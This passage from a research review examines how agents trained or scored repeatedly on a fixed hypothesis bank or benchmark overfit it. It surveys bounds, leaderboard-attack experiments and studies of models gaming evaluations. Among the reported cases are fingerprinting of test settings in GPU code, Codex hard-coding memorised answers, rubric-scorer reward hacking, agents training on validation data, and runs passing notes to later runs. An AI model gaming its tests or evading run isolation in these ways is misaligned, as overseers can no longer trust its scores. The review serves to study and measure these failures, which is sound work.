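The limits so far describe how fast a score could become unreliable. Gallego's second theorem describes an attack that makes it unreliable at nearly the rate the bit count allows. The theorem assumes what Gallego calls richness, meaning that programs can recognise which group a test case belongs to and perform better or worse accordingly.

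In a hypothesis bank, the groups might be 12 subfields that are equally common in the literature. A bank of 48 randomly drawn rivals won't contain exactly four from each. The agent pairs up the subfields and, for each pair, compares an ordinary policy with one that does well on the first subfield and badly on the second. It learns from the winner which subfield has more rivals in the bank. After six comparisons, the agent adopts a policy that does well on the subfield with more rivals in each pair and badly on the other.

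This gains nothing in the literature as a whole, where the good and bad subfields are equally common. The score against the bank rises on average by at least:

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{g}{m}}$$

Here *g* is the number of groups, *m* is the number of rivals and σ is how far the policy can move its score up or down on a group. The theorem requires at least four rivals per group. The attack uses *g*/2 comparisons, so the inflation grows with √(*k*/*m*), as the one-bit bound does. With 12 groups, 48 rivals and the largest possible σ, the formula guarantees about 3 points of inflation on a 100-point scale. Gallego's simulations gave about 14 points from six bits of feedback. The one-bit bound allows up to 29 points at 95% confidence, so it isn't wildly pessimistic in this case.

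Richness is realistic for an agent that designs experiments, because a language model can usually tell a theory of memory from a theory of perception and can always choose a poor experiment. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would find a policy that uses these abilities. Gallego's evidence on that point comes from language models writing graphics-processor code, which often tuned their programs to the tested settings without being told to.

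Gallego also proves a partial converse. If the population is so varied that each case is very unlikely to turn up, an agent gains almost nothing by preparing special treatment for a few named cases. This offers little protection here, because the proof uses a list of names that doesn't depend on the sample, whereas an agent that reads each rival's description during training can learn the names of the rivals in the bank. An agent can also avoid the limit by grouping cases. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely cases, singling out individual cases achieved almost nothing, but sorting them into broad ranges restored most of the inflation.

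### Scores on several criteria

If the developer announces a single overall score only when it sets a new record, most attempts produce no announcement, and the agent learns little from them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that much of this protection against overfitting can disappear when the scores cover several criteria.

Take two criteria, theories of memory and theories of perception, and three policies with these failure rates:

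| Policy | Memory | Perception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 50% |

Each policy is best under some weighting of the criteria. If only the average counts, policy 3 sets no record and its score stays hidden. But a user who cares only about perception will rank it first, so a leaderboard that serves this user has to reveal its score.

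In Allouah and Duchi's formal setting, a user makes *k* submissions. At each round the user names a weighting of the criteria, and the evaluator reports only the best score so far under that weighting. For any fixed number of criteria, the required test set grows with log *k*, as it would without adaptivity. But the number of policies that can each be clearly the best under some weighting grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With about log *k* criteria, every submission can be the best so far under the weighting named in its round, so the evaluator can end up reporting the latest submission's own score every time. This is equivalent to answering arbitrary adaptive questions, which requires a test set of order √*k*. For 16,000 submissions, log *k* is about 10 and √*k* is about 126, ignoring constants.

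The requirement still reaches √*k* if the evaluator withholds the scores and announces only which submission is best, because an attacker can enter a submission with an unknown score alongside one with a known score, see which wins, and repeat this to narrow down the unknown score. Restricting the weightings helps. If users can rank submissions on only one criterion at a time, the lower bound doesn't reach √*k* until there are about as many criteria as submissions.

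They also attacked four real collections of language-model tests, using archived results. For each collection, they picked two models with different strengths and generated thousands of random rules for sending each question to one model or the other. They submitted the rules, kept those that got favourable feedback, and combined them into a final rule by majority vote, as in the boosting attack. The feedback came from one part of the questions, and they used a held-out part to measure true performance.

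Under *scalar* feedback, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. Under *Pareto* feedback, the attacker saw a rule's score on every task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, across 250 runs, of the largest difference during a run between the published best score and the best held-out score. A false winner is a final rule that beat every genuine model on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

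| Benchmark (criteria) | Score gap in points, Pareto | Score gap in points, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities (5) | 6.4 | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench (6) | 10.5 | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite (10) | 4.6 | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM (6) | 11.9 | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. No final rule came first on the held-out questions. The reason the two kinds of feedback differ is clearest on HELM Lite, where Pareto feedback revealed the scores of about 13,000 random rules per run, while scalar feedback revealed almost none.

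Requiring a clear margin before releasing a score reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin cut false winners to 67% under Pareto feedback and 8% under scalar feedback. Very large margins made the published scores less accurate again because they also held back real improvements.

These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Even so, false winners were common under scalar feedback on three of the four benchmarks, so returning only a single score isn't safe either.

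### Does naming the separated rivals count?

A developer might want to tell the agent which rival hypotheses an experiment separated, because this helps it learn. This may count as feedback on several criteria, but that is an inference, since Allouah and Duchi studied only benchmarks.

A report that gives a score for each family of theories fits the paper's setting directly, because each family is a criterion and anyone with the family scores can compute any weighting of them. A bank with ten or so families could therefore enter the unfavorable regime during a long training run, but we can't say exactly where that regime begins because the constants are unknown.

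A report on individual rivals is worse. In the toy bank, each rival needs either experiment A or experiment B. An agent that picks A for every rival and then learns which ones it separated knows the right choice for all 50. Its next attempt scores 100% on the bank and still 50% on fresh rivals. The bit count gives the same warning, because a report on *m* rivals contains *m* bits. Put *k* = *m* into the formula and the error is at least:

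$$\sqrt{\frac{m\ln 2}{2m}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}} \approx 0.59$$

The size of the bank cancels out, so a single such report uses up the whole guarantee whether the bank holds 50 rivals or 50,000.

Reinforcement learning may give feedback on individual rival hypotheses. In a simulated training episode with a realised reward, one rival is true, and the reward measures how well the agent's experiments singled it out. Over many episodes, the training process receives something close to a separate score for each rival, whereas a leaderboard publishes an average over all its cases. Expected information gain reveals less about the true rival because it averages over the possible outcomes, but it is still computed from this bank's predictions for the particular experiment.

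### Worst cases and real banks

These bounds all describe the worst case. The lower bounds assume an analyst who is trying to overfit the test set, and the upper bounds have to hold for that analyst too. Ordinary benchmark users have often overfit much less. One explanation, proposed by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best and ignore other results. This doesn't carry over well to reinforcement learning, where the algorithm updates on every reward, including small differences that a person would dismiss as noise. But the algorithm can also learn real skill from those rewards, which no worst-case bound takes into account.

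The sampling assumption can fail in the other direction, making a bank less reliable than the formulas suggest. Theorists borrow from each other's published work, so the rivals in a bank may not be independent. If a bank of 100 rivals consists of ten groups of ten near-identical theories, it holds about as much information as ten independent rivals. The error for a single measurement is then ±0.43 rather than ±0.136, before any reuse.

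Discrimination reward is also not a simple average over rivals. Suppose the score is the share of *pairs* of rivals that an experiment separates. Replacing one rival affects every pair it belongs to, so each rival can change the score twice as much as it would in an average. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to scores of this kind, then requires four times as many rivals, or about 7,700 for 50 one-bit releases at ±0.1.

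If a developer puts every published theory of a phenomenon into the bank, the literature has no fresh rivals left. The score is then exact for existing theories, with no sampling error. But the developer wants to know how the agent will do on theories that nobody has proposed yet. Those theories aren't drawn from the same population, so the formula can't guarantee its performance on them, however many rivals the bank holds.

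## What has been found in agents that choose experiments between given rivals?

Two groups published results in 2026 on training a language model with information-gain rewards. Kriz and colleagues scored their agent against one fixed bank, so their study is the closest to the problem. Hartmann and colleagues used candidates that changed at every turn. Both groups' agents improved on subjects they had not trained on, so repeated reward can teach an agent something that is useful outside its own bank. It is harder to establish how much better the agents did on familiar rivals than on fresh ones.

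### At least 32,000 rewards from 200 animals

The bank in Kriz and colleagues' main experiment is the list of 200 animals mentioned earlier. In the practice games, 100 of them took turns as the secret animal, and the other 100 appeared only as candidates in the reward calculation. GPT-5 played 250 games, and the researchers took 1,200 unfinished positions from them. The agent, a small model called Gemma-4-E4B, proposed eight questions from each position. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compared each question's reward with the average of the eight.

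Training ran for 250 updates with a batch size of 128, so the agent received at least 32,000 rewards computed from the same list. Under the worst-case formula, the possible error for a bank of 200 stays within ±0.2 for only 17 one-bit releases. The formula gives no guarantee after 32,000 detailed rewards, yet the agent got better at games about plants and countries, so ordinary training evidently did less harm than the worst case.

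In their main test, Kriz and colleagues use animals they call held out, meaning that none was ever the secret animal in training. But these animals come from the same list of 200, so they influenced the agent's reward throughout training. The test is therefore easy to misread as a test against new rivals.

A second agent is a better comparison. Its bank held only 100 practice animals and no test animals. Each agent played 150 games per category.

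| Games solved | Bank of 100 | Bank of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 41.3% | 43.3% |
| Plants | 28.0% | 40.7% |

The two agents differ by only three games on animals, although the test animals were familiar to only one of them. If the agents had overfitted heavily to their training lists, the one with the smaller bank should have done much worse. The plant result is less reassuring, because one agent solved 19 fewer games than the other. Both had gained about 0.48 bits per question on animals, so that score could not have been used to predict the gap.

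Adaptive overfitting could explain the 19 games, since each animal in a smaller bank has more influence on the reward. But a smaller bank also offers fewer distinctions to learn from, and that weakness is present from the first update. Chance could also have contributed, because the researchers repeated the tests but not the training.

### Exact for the list

The derivation in Kriz and colleagues' appendix shows why their reward is exact only over the listed hypotheses. Other methods often estimate the information gain from a sample of hypotheses and outcomes. With 200 animals and three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), a program can average over every combination instead, which leaves no sampling error. But the result is exact only for the small world that the list, its weights and GPT-5's estimates of the answers define, and a different list would give the same question a different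 exact value. (In practice the program also drops animals that have become very improbable.)

Twelve of the 200 entries in the printed list are tigers, including the Siberian tiger and the Amur tiger, which are the same animal. As an opening question, "Is it a tiger?" splits the list 12 to 188 and yields 0.33 bits, compared with 0.05 bits if only one of the 200 entries were a tiger. "Honey bee" and "honeybee" are also separate entries, so no question about the animal itself could distinguish them.

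Nobody has reported that the agent learned to ask about tigers, and a question that halves the list earns a higher reward. But a hypothesis bank taken from a literature could easily contain twelve variants of one popular theory, and the reward would then be too high for experiments that single out that theory.

### When only some of the rivals are ever true

Only 100 of the 200 animals, the practice animals, were used as the correct animal in training. This would matter if the reward used the actual answer to each question instead of averaging over the possible answers. Suppose the answer to some question is yes for 50 of the 200 animals, and all 50 are practice animals. The expected information gain is 0.81 bits, which assumes a yes in a quarter of games. But half of the practice games produce a yes. The reward is 2 bits for a yes and 0.42 bits for a no, so it averages 1.21 bits in practice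 games. That is more than the 1 bit from a question that splits both the full list and the practice animals in half.

Kriz and colleagues derive the general rule:

$$\text{average realised reward} = \mathrm{EIG}_{\text{practice}} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{practice}} \,\|\, P_{\text{bank}}\big)$$

The first term, 1 bit in the example, is the information gained about which practice animal is the secret one. The second, 0.21 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answers in the practice games depart from the answers the bank predicts. An agent can therefore earn extra reward by learning which rivals tend to be true in training, but this knowledge won't help it anywhere else.

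Kriz and colleagues trained one agent on each kind of reward. The agent trained on the expected reward solved 43.3% of the animal games, and the one trained on the realised reward solved 34.0%. The expected reward also worked better for plants and countries, but worse for celebrities. They think the main advantage is that averaging removes the luck of a single draw, though they say they haven't shown this to be the only cause. The extra term may have contributed, since none of the test animals had appeared in practice.

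### Tests with meaningless names

A side experiment in Kriz and colleagues' paper, designed to study planning ahead, also gives a clear example of memorising. An agent had to identify one of 32 diseases using 25 tests with arbitrary labels. Each of 24 tests was informative in only one of three contexts. The remaining test revealed the context, and therefore which tests would be informative, but gave no information about the disease.

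An agent rewarded only for the next result favoured an ordinary disease test. An agent rewarded over two steps learned to start with the context test almost every time. After five tests, the second agent's results identified the disease in 75.0% of cases, compared with 30.2% for the first agent.

The label on the test that revealed the context didn't indicate what the test did, so the agent must have learned from the reward which label to choose. With new labels, its opening move would be useless. The evaluation used the same labels as training and covered all 96 combinations of disease and context, so it doesn't measure how much performance would drop with new labels. Real experiments come with meaningful descriptions, which give an agent something more general to learn. But the result shows that 250 updates are enough to teach a small model a habit specific to one bank.

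### From lists of diseases to patients

Kriz and colleagues trained a separate agent on three lists of 50 diseases and tested it on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient. The agent asked five questions, and GPT-5 then chose a diagnosis. On 95 dermatology cases whose diagnoses were absent from the dermatology list, accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7%. On 92 cases from specialties outside the three lists, it rose from 84.8% to 90.2%.

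These gains amount to four and five patients, with standard errors of two to four percentage points. The researchers matched diagnoses by name without merging synonyms, so some of the "absent" diseases may have been on the list under another name. Their main results leave out 54 dermatology cases whose diagnoses were on the list. Comparing the improvement on those 54 cases with that on the 95 would have given a rough estimate of the transfer gap.

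### Candidates that change every turn

Hartmann and colleagues calculated rewards using 15 of the candidates that their model generated at each turn. The secret objects came from a list of 1,000 in 20 categories, such as fruit, rivers and professions. Each of the 40 training rounds used 100 objects drawn at random from the list, so each object came up about four times. The model also earned 5 points for naming the object and lost 1 point for each question that did not name it.

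The tests used 100 animals and 100 plants, and neither category was among the 20.

| Model | Test category | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Animals | 7.6% | 21.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | Plants | 6.8% | 16.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | Animals | 35.0% | 39.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | Plants | 11.8% | 13.6% |

The smaller model clearly learned something that carries over, but it may not be experimental design. After training, it named specific objects earlier in the game, so part of the gain could come from guessing more readily. Hartmann and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the effects of the two rewards. On MediQ, with no medical training, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one. The paper doesn't report scores on the 20 practice categories, so they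 can't be compared with the scores on animals and plants.

Kriz and colleagues trained a version of this method without the reward for guessing. Their own agent, which uses a fixed list of candidates, did better on animals, plants and countries and about as well on celebrities. If changing the candidates were a large advantage, one would expect their agent to do worse. However, their agent also practised reasoning before each question and used a much larger model to predict the answers. Either difference could have outweighed any harm from the fixed list.

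### Hypotheses from published biology

Language models already know a great deal about animals and plants, which may make transfer look easier than it would be in science. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) trained models on real hypotheses from three fields: drug effects on cancer cells, gene-editing screens and human genetics. The model reads a series of experimental results and states the probability that a hypothesis is true. This is indirect evidence, because the training rewards accurate probabilities rather than information gain.

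With 32,000 training hypotheses per field, the best version predicted well on new hypotheses from the same three fields. Igoe and colleagues then trained it on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of its performance when tested on the drug data but only 26% on the genetics data. In an unfamiliar field, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it was much worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones. A small transfer gap within one field may therefore be a poor guide to performance in another.

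### A peak that none of the equations predicted

Cang studied agents that write their own rival hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to find the equation of a simulated system with three adjustable inputs. The output fell smoothly along one input, except for a narrow peak that covered 7% of the range. The starting data came from four random settings outside the peak. In each of 12 rounds, an agent saw its best equations so far, proposed up to three new ones and chose two settings to measure. Both agents ran the same 32 trials, with the peak in a different place each time.

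| Search method | Trials that reached the peak | Trials solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 | 7 |
| Random settings | 82% expected | no equations |
| Halving the widest gap | 32 of 32 | no equations |

Each of the 24 random measurements has a 93% chance of missing the peak, so the chance that at least one hits it is 1 − 0.93²⁴, or 82%. The method of halving the widest gap had some help, because it was given the input to search along.

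The agents did worse than random search because of how the program ranked their equations. It added a penalty for every adjustable parameter, and a peak needs three, for its height, position and width. With 32 measurements, the penalty for three parameters is 3 × ln 32 = 10.4 points. Without a measurement inside the peak, these parameters don't improve the fit, so smooth curves always ranked first. Those curves predicted nearly the same values across the unmeasured gap and differed most at the low end of the range, where the output was steepest. The top three equations disagreed most inside the peak region in at most 2% of rounds.

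In a typical trial, GPT-6.1-Sol measured where the disagreement between its leading equations was 92% of the largest available, compared with 48% for Sonnet 5.5. But GPT-6.1-Sol's leading equations typically differed by at most 0.68 times the noise in a single measurement, so it spent most of its budget trying to distinguish curves that were almost identical.

Disagreement is only part of the explanation. About four-fifths of both agents' settings along the important input were whole numbers, and neither agent reached any of the nine peaks that lay between two whole numbers. Favoring whole numbers would keep an agent from finding those peaks, however it rated its equations.

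A measurement inside the peak could correct the search if there was time to follow it up. Cang ran 32 more trials with Sonnet 5.5, for a total of 64. The model solved all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions inside the peak, and one of the 22 in which it measured only one or two.

These agents had no reused bank, so the study shows only the blind region that comes from choosing experiments on which the rivals disagree. But discrimination reward would encourage the same choices, and the agent that favoured them more strongly found less. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two agents, which differ in many other ways.

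### When the true model isn't among the candidates

A bank that omits the truth can mislead an agent, as the bank of eight did earlier. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out that further measurements won't add the missing equation, so their system lets a language model add equations during the search. A program fits each equation, keeps those with the most support and shows the language model where they fit the data poorly. For example, a curved pattern in the errors of a straight-line fit suggests a curve. On four simulated benchmarks, their system had a lower final prediction error than the other language-model agents they tested.

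Cang's agents could also add equations whenever they liked, and most of their trials still failed. Errors can only suggest a new equation in places where somebody has taken a measurement. An agent needs a reason to measure where its current equations agree, and Yuh and colleagues' criterion for choosing experiments supplies a small one:

$$I(Y; M, \Theta) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; \Theta \mid M)$$

The first term is the information that outcome *Y* gives about which equation *M* is right, as in discrimination reward. The second is the information *Y* gives about the equation's unknown numbers, Θ. In the example of the dying plants, watering earned nothing because all four hypotheses gave recovery a probability of 0.1. If each hypothesis instead allowed that probability to be either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal chances, watering would earn 0.05 bits, still far less than the soil experiment. If every candidate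 gives the same wrong prediction the same fixed probability, both terms are zero.

Éltető and colleagues replaced all their candidates in every cycle. Early on, their networks were too simple to match the simulated learner. After 100 experiments, the system had recovered the correct structure in all eight runs for each of two kinds of learner, while random experiments needed 1,000. They compared the system with random and expert-designed experiments, but not with the same search over a fixed set of candidates, so it is unclear how much replacing the candidates helped.

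They also tested the experiment search alone, with two given rivals that differed only in how fast they learn. The best experiment rewarded one option, then both, then the other, switching just as the two learners' behaviour was becoming similar. For pairs with other learning speeds, the search found the same pattern stretched or compressed, so the ideal timing depends on the rivals' speeds. An agent trained on one bank with fixed speeds might learn that timing rather than the general rule of switching as the rivals' behaviour becomes similar.

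### The missing measurement

None of these studies tracks the transfer gap while an agent trains on one fixed bank. Kriz and colleagues come closest, but they compared familiar and unfamiliar subjects using only agents that had finished training. Their results can't show whether a gap was still growing at update 250, or whether an earlier version of the agent would have done better on plants. To find out, they would have had to save the agent at intervals and test each version on animals from the bank and on equally varied animals from outside it.

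They also didn't train a comparison agent on new animals at every update, so even a clear gap at the end of training wouldn't have shown that reuse caused it.

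## Do agents scored repeatedly on one fixed set overfit it?

Researchers have measured gaps similar to the transfer gap for other fixed scores, including benchmarks, rubrics, games and maths problems. Agents often overfitted when their score came from a few cases they could recognise, but hardly overfitted when they saw only an overall score from thousands of cases. A hypothesis bank is closer to a small set of recognisable cases.

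### Programs tuned to the test settings

Gallego also studied language models that repeatedly improve a program against the same tests. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up short graphics-processor programs for 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model revised the best program so far. The test system measured the new program's speed and correctness in three settings, such as three input sizes, and kept it only if it scored higher. After the last round, Gallego tested the best program in a setting the search had not used.

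No prompt included an instruction to game the tests, and the task descriptions required programs that would work in general. In the tested settings, 53 of the winners ran at least 5% faster than the original program. In the held-out setting, 16 of those 53 gave wrong results or were less than 5% faster. The table gives the causes, with speeds as multiples of the original program's speed.

| Cause | Programs | Example | Tested settings | Held-out setting |
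|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 9 | A fast path for the one parameter value that every test used | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers on unmeasured cases | 2 | An incorrect constant in code that never ran during the search | 36.5 | Wrong results |
| Strategy that suits only the tested data | 3 | A method that is fast only when the data are evenly spread | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Benign | 2 | A real improvement that couldn't show because memory speed already limited both programs | 1.40 | 1.01 |

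A program can overfit its tests without containing any line that checks which setting it is in. Opus 4.7 rewrote a multiplication routine that the tested version of one program used three times and the held-out version used fifteen times. The new routine doubled the speed of the tested version but slowed the held-out version to a third of its original speed, because that version ran out of the processor's fastest storage. In ten rounds of written reasoning, the model never mentioned the held-out version. An agent could similarly come to favour experiments that suit its hypothesis bank without reasoning about which rival hypotheses are in it.

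Explicit rules didn't prevent fingerprinting either. One task description forbade programs from fixing parameter values in advance. The winning program read the value at run time, which the rule allowed, and switched to a special fast path if the value was 2.

Three of the task descriptions had accidentally named the held-out setting. As a controlled test, Gallego reran those three tasks with all three models, once with the disclosure and once without it. With the disclosure, four winners contained a special branch for the held-out setting. All four branches disappeared when Gallego removed the disclosure.

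The number of winners that passed the held-out test hardly changed (7 of 9 with the disclosure and 8 of 9 without), because most of the programs were fast in that setting anyway. But in one case the disclosure had hidden a failure. GPT-5.5's program for a cryptographic transform ran 2.31 times as fast as the original in the held-out setting when the description named that setting, and only 0.68 times as fast when it didn't. On another task, GPT-5.5 prepared for the held-out setting even without the disclosure, because the held-out value was a well-known public standard. A model trained on the literature might prepare for a hidden bank of published theories in the same way.

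The classification of causes is less certain than the speeds. A language model assigned the causes, and a second model, without access to the first one's answers, assigned the same cause to 15 of 21 programs. Their answers matched for 18 programs on the simpler question of whether the program had gamed the tests. Gallego also ran each model only once per task. When he repeated three of the runs, one failure recurred through a different fingerprint, one success recurred, and the third run's speed gain didn't recur.

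It is also unclear how much of this is adaptive overfitting. The held-out settings differed from the tested ones by design. In the first example in the table, the parameter was 2 in every test and 3 in the held-out setting, so new settings drawn from the same narrow range would also have left out 3. The failure to transfer is therefore partly due to a weak bank, as with the list of mammals, where asking "Is it a mammal?" never earned a reward. Gallego would have needed a second group of runs, with new settings in every round, to separate the two causes. Also, 37 of the 53 winners did transfer, some to very different settings.

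### Memorised verses

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) gives a plainer example of memorising. In it, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had to write a program that finds which Quran verses appear in an error-filled transcript of a recitation and splits the transcript by verse. The agents worked directly on the 258 transcripts that determined their score. After each change, the agent measured the program's error and kept the change if the error fell. Each agent made three attempts of up to 30 changes or one hour.

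Both agents arrived at much the same algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 changes with an average error of 0.078, on a scale where a program that never answers scores 2. Codex made between 16 and 30 changes and reduced the error to 0.007, largely by memorising answers. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One of Codex's programs matched a single garbled transcript directly to the right verse. Memorising was easy because the test system printed the correct verse numbers whenever the program got a transcript wrong.

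In a second study, the researchers set aside 107 of the transcripts and told both agents about this. They also stopped printing the correct verses and isolated each attempt from the others. Codex no longer wrote verse numbers into its programs in any of its three attempts. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the result doesn't show that telling an agent about held-out cases is enough to stop it from memorising.

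Codex's average error was still 0.231 higher on the held-out transcripts than on the practice ones, compared with 0.052 for Claude Code. Most of that difference came from a single transcript. One of Codex's programs mistook one of the only two non-recitations in the held-out set for a recitation, which added 0.5 to that program's error. Without that part of the score, the gaps are 0.065 and 0.052, and Codex had the lower held-out error (0.085 against 0.121). Its extra fitting to the practice transcripts was wasted effort but did no visible harm. A few rare cases could likewise account for most of the transfer gap on a small hypothesis bank.

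The isolation was necessary because the agents had found other ways to pass information between runs. The researchers discarded one Codex run that had read another run's unfinished solution through a shared version-control history. Claude Code twice saved notes addressed to future runs. If agents can share information between runs, a developer has to count the rewards released across every run that uses the bank.

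### A scorer with blind spots

In the kernel and Quran studies, the language models' weights stayed fixed and only their programs changed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes how Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A second language model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

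The researchers compared a weak scorer, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both against a panel of three stronger models that had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training scorer had newly accepted and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

| Training scorer | Subject | New credits rejected by all three panel models |
|---|---|---|
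| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The scorer typically erred by accepting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that covered the right topic without making the required claim. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak scorer peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, though its training reward kept rising throughout.

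The percentages come from test questions, so the model can't have earned those credits by memorising the answers to its training questions. It had learned a style of answer that misleads the scorer on any question, which is closer to tampering with the scorer than to adaptive overfitting. If a language model estimates the predictions in a hypothesis bank, the transfer gap would reveal such a problem only if the developer used a different estimator for the fresh rivals.

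A more accurate scorer didn't fully solve the problem. After medical training with the strong scorer, panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they followed the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that lopsided rubrics caused the decline. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. They haven't shown that this was the cause, and they trained each model only once, but the result resembles the neglect of watering in the dying plants example.

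### Research agents that hardly overfitted

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) found much less overfitting. Their agents, built on Claude Opus, developed machine learning models for eight tasks that included classifying images, predicting income from census data and modelling text. An agent trained a model, received its score on a validation set, and decided what to try next, for up to several hundred rounds. The researchers used a separate holdout set, which the agent never saw, to measure how good each model really was. Validation and holdout scores stayed close together on all eight tasks.

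They suggest that good machine learning strategies are short. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but its final strategy consists of a few familiar choices, such as network type, learning rate and batch size. Such a short list can encode few peculiarities of the validation set.

They tested this idea by making a second agent reproduce the first one's work:

1. The first agent, the explorer, searches for a good model using the validation scores.
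2. A compressor reads the record of the search and describes the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, receives the description and the training data. It has no access to the validation set, the explorer's code or the record of the search.
4. The researchers compare the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

The explorers improved on their previous best 41 times across the eight tasks. In 38 cases, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it. The three failures were all on image classification, where the description left out important details. For one language-modelling strategy with about 30 unusual choices, a 16-token description was enough, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens. Reproducers given a blank description only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions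 carried useful information.

In a second experiment, the explorer received a *one-bit reward*, which showed only whether the latest attempt beat the best one so far. On all eight tasks, it did as well as or slightly better than an explorer that was given full scores, so the agents evidently didn't need the exact numbers.

One-bit feedback also gives a stronger guarantee than counting one bit per submission would suggest. The researchers allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the only unknown is where the other six fall among the remaining 49:

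$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

That is about 24 bits of information instead of 50. With 5,000 validation cases, the final model's accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its validation score at 95% confidence. A sharper calculation reduced the margin to 2.5 points or less on the five classification tasks. The actual gaps between validation and holdout scores ranged from 0 to 1.9 points.

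Human researchers have also reused test sets with less overfitting than the worst case allows. Bertran and colleagues describe two studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 using the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over, which suggests that reuse wasn't the main cause of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred machine learning competitions on Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

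Some evidence on ordinary reuse is less favourable. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues, which found that automated searches for good training settings often overfitted their validation data. The effect was usually mild, but the searches sometimes chose settings that worked worse than the defaults.

### The same agents under pressure to win

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make their agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise the validation score by any means and let them read individual validation examples. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images in one case) or added incorrect labels. The agents responded by training their models on the validation data.

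Of 102 improvements recorded in these runs, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the holdout score. The researchers then repeated the reproduction test with 128-token descriptions and flagged a model whenever the reproducer's score fell more than 5% short of the explorer's. This flagged all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. The reproducer had no validation data to train on, so it couldn't match the part of the explorer's score that came from training on that data.

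This overfitting was easy to detect because the agents had copied the validation set into their training data. An agent rewarded against a bank might instead pick up many small habits that each add a little to its score, which would be harder to detect. Bertran and colleagues say they didn't try to model every subtle form of overuse.

The experiment helps explain why the studies disagree. In the ordinary condition, the agents received one number computed from at least 5,000 cases they couldn't see. Gallego's models received separate results for three settings and could write programs that recognised the settings. Codex worked on 258 transcripts and could read the right answers. When Bertran and colleagues gave their own agents access to individual cases, those agents overfitted too, but the instructions also changed, so the access alone may not have been responsible.

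### Training that changes the weights

An agent trained on a bank changes its weights after every batch of rewards, so it can memorise the bank directly. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a program generates every level. They trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. A ninth played a new level in every episode, about 2 million in all. All nine received the same amount of training, and the same program generated the test levels.

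As in the comparison suggested earlier for a hypothesis bank, the agents differed only in how often they trained on the same levels. They overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 levels and still overfitted noticeably with 16,000. The agent trained without a fixed set did best on the test levels. A deeper network did better on new levels at every set size, and so did agents that took more random actions during training, but in both cases the agents still needed thousands of training levels.

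CoinRun agents start with no knowledge of the game, whereas a language model starts with a lot of knowledge about experiments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small language model on a single selected algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The model's score on 500 other maths problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

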